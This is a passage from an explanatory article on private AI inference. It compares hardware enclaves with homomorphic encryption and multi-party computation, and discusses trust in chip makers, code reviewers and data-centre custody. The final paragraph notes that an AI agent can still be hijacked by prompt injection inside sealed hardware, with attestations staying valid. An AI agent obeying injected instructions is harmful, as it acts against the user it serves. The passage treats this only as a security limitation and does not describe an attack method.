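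Separating the operator from the hardware also reduces the risk. An operator who runs an AEGIS router on a server rented from Amazon can't attach anything to the server's memory without help from someone in Amazon's data centre.

### Computing on encrypted data

Alice wouldn't need an enclave if the provider could do its work without decrypting her data, and some encryption methods allow this for simple calculations. Using the same numbers as in the blind signature, she can encrypt 2 and 3 by cubing them and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, which gives 8 and 27. The provider multiplies these to get 216, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 18. Alice decrypts 18 with her private exponent and gets 6, so the provider has multiplied 2 by 3 without seeing either number or the answer.

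This simple method can only multiply, and it isn't secure with such small numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication on encrypted data, which is enough for any calculation, including those in a language model. With it, she would no longer have to trust the chip maker or the owner of the building to keep her data secret.

However, it is far too slow for language models. Anderson and colleagues write that the best methods fall short by many orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a method were 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take almost 14 hours. By comparison, AEGIS's enclave adds a few milliseconds.

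Multi-party computation instead splits the data among several providers, who can read it only if enough of them work together. Anderson and colleagues consider this somewhat weaker protection, and still infeasible in practice for language models. Both techniques can already handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times as much computation.

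Encryption also doesn't show that the provider did the right calculation. A provider could run a cheaper model on Alice's encrypted question and return an encrypted answer, and she would need a separate proof to detect the substitution.

### Trust in the chip maker, the reviewers and the data centre

With an enclave, Alice no longer has to trust every administrator who can log in to the server, but she has to trust the chip maker completely. The chip maker certifies the keys that sign attestations, so it could certify a false enclave. It could also design the chip with a hidden way to copy data, and Anderson and colleagues argue that no practical design can rule this out. The risk is greatest when one company makes the chips, writes the software and runs the data centre, as Google does for its AI chips and Apple does for its original service. Using hardware from two independent vendors helps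 only if the client requires attestations of the software from both.

She also relies on whoever reads the code. Her phone can confirm that a program matches an entry in a public log, but not that anyone has reviewed that entry. Companies update their software often, so a review of last year's version may be of little use in judging what is running today. Publishing the code still has some value if nobody reads it immediately, because a company that released a malicious version would leave lasting evidence.

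An attestation cannot show the guards, locks and procedures that physical custody depends on, so users have to rely on the owner's word or on outside auditors. For example, Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), which comes with a report from the accountants Ernst & Young, covers the period from May 2025 to April 2026 for the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. Alice can learn from it about Apple's procedures over that year, but not about the particular server that has her request.

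Sealed hardware doesn't protect Alice's agent from prompt injection either, and the attestation remains valid when an injection succeeds. The provider can't help her find out what happened, because it has deleted the request. She would have to keep her own record of what her agent read, and protect it as carefully as the messages it contains.
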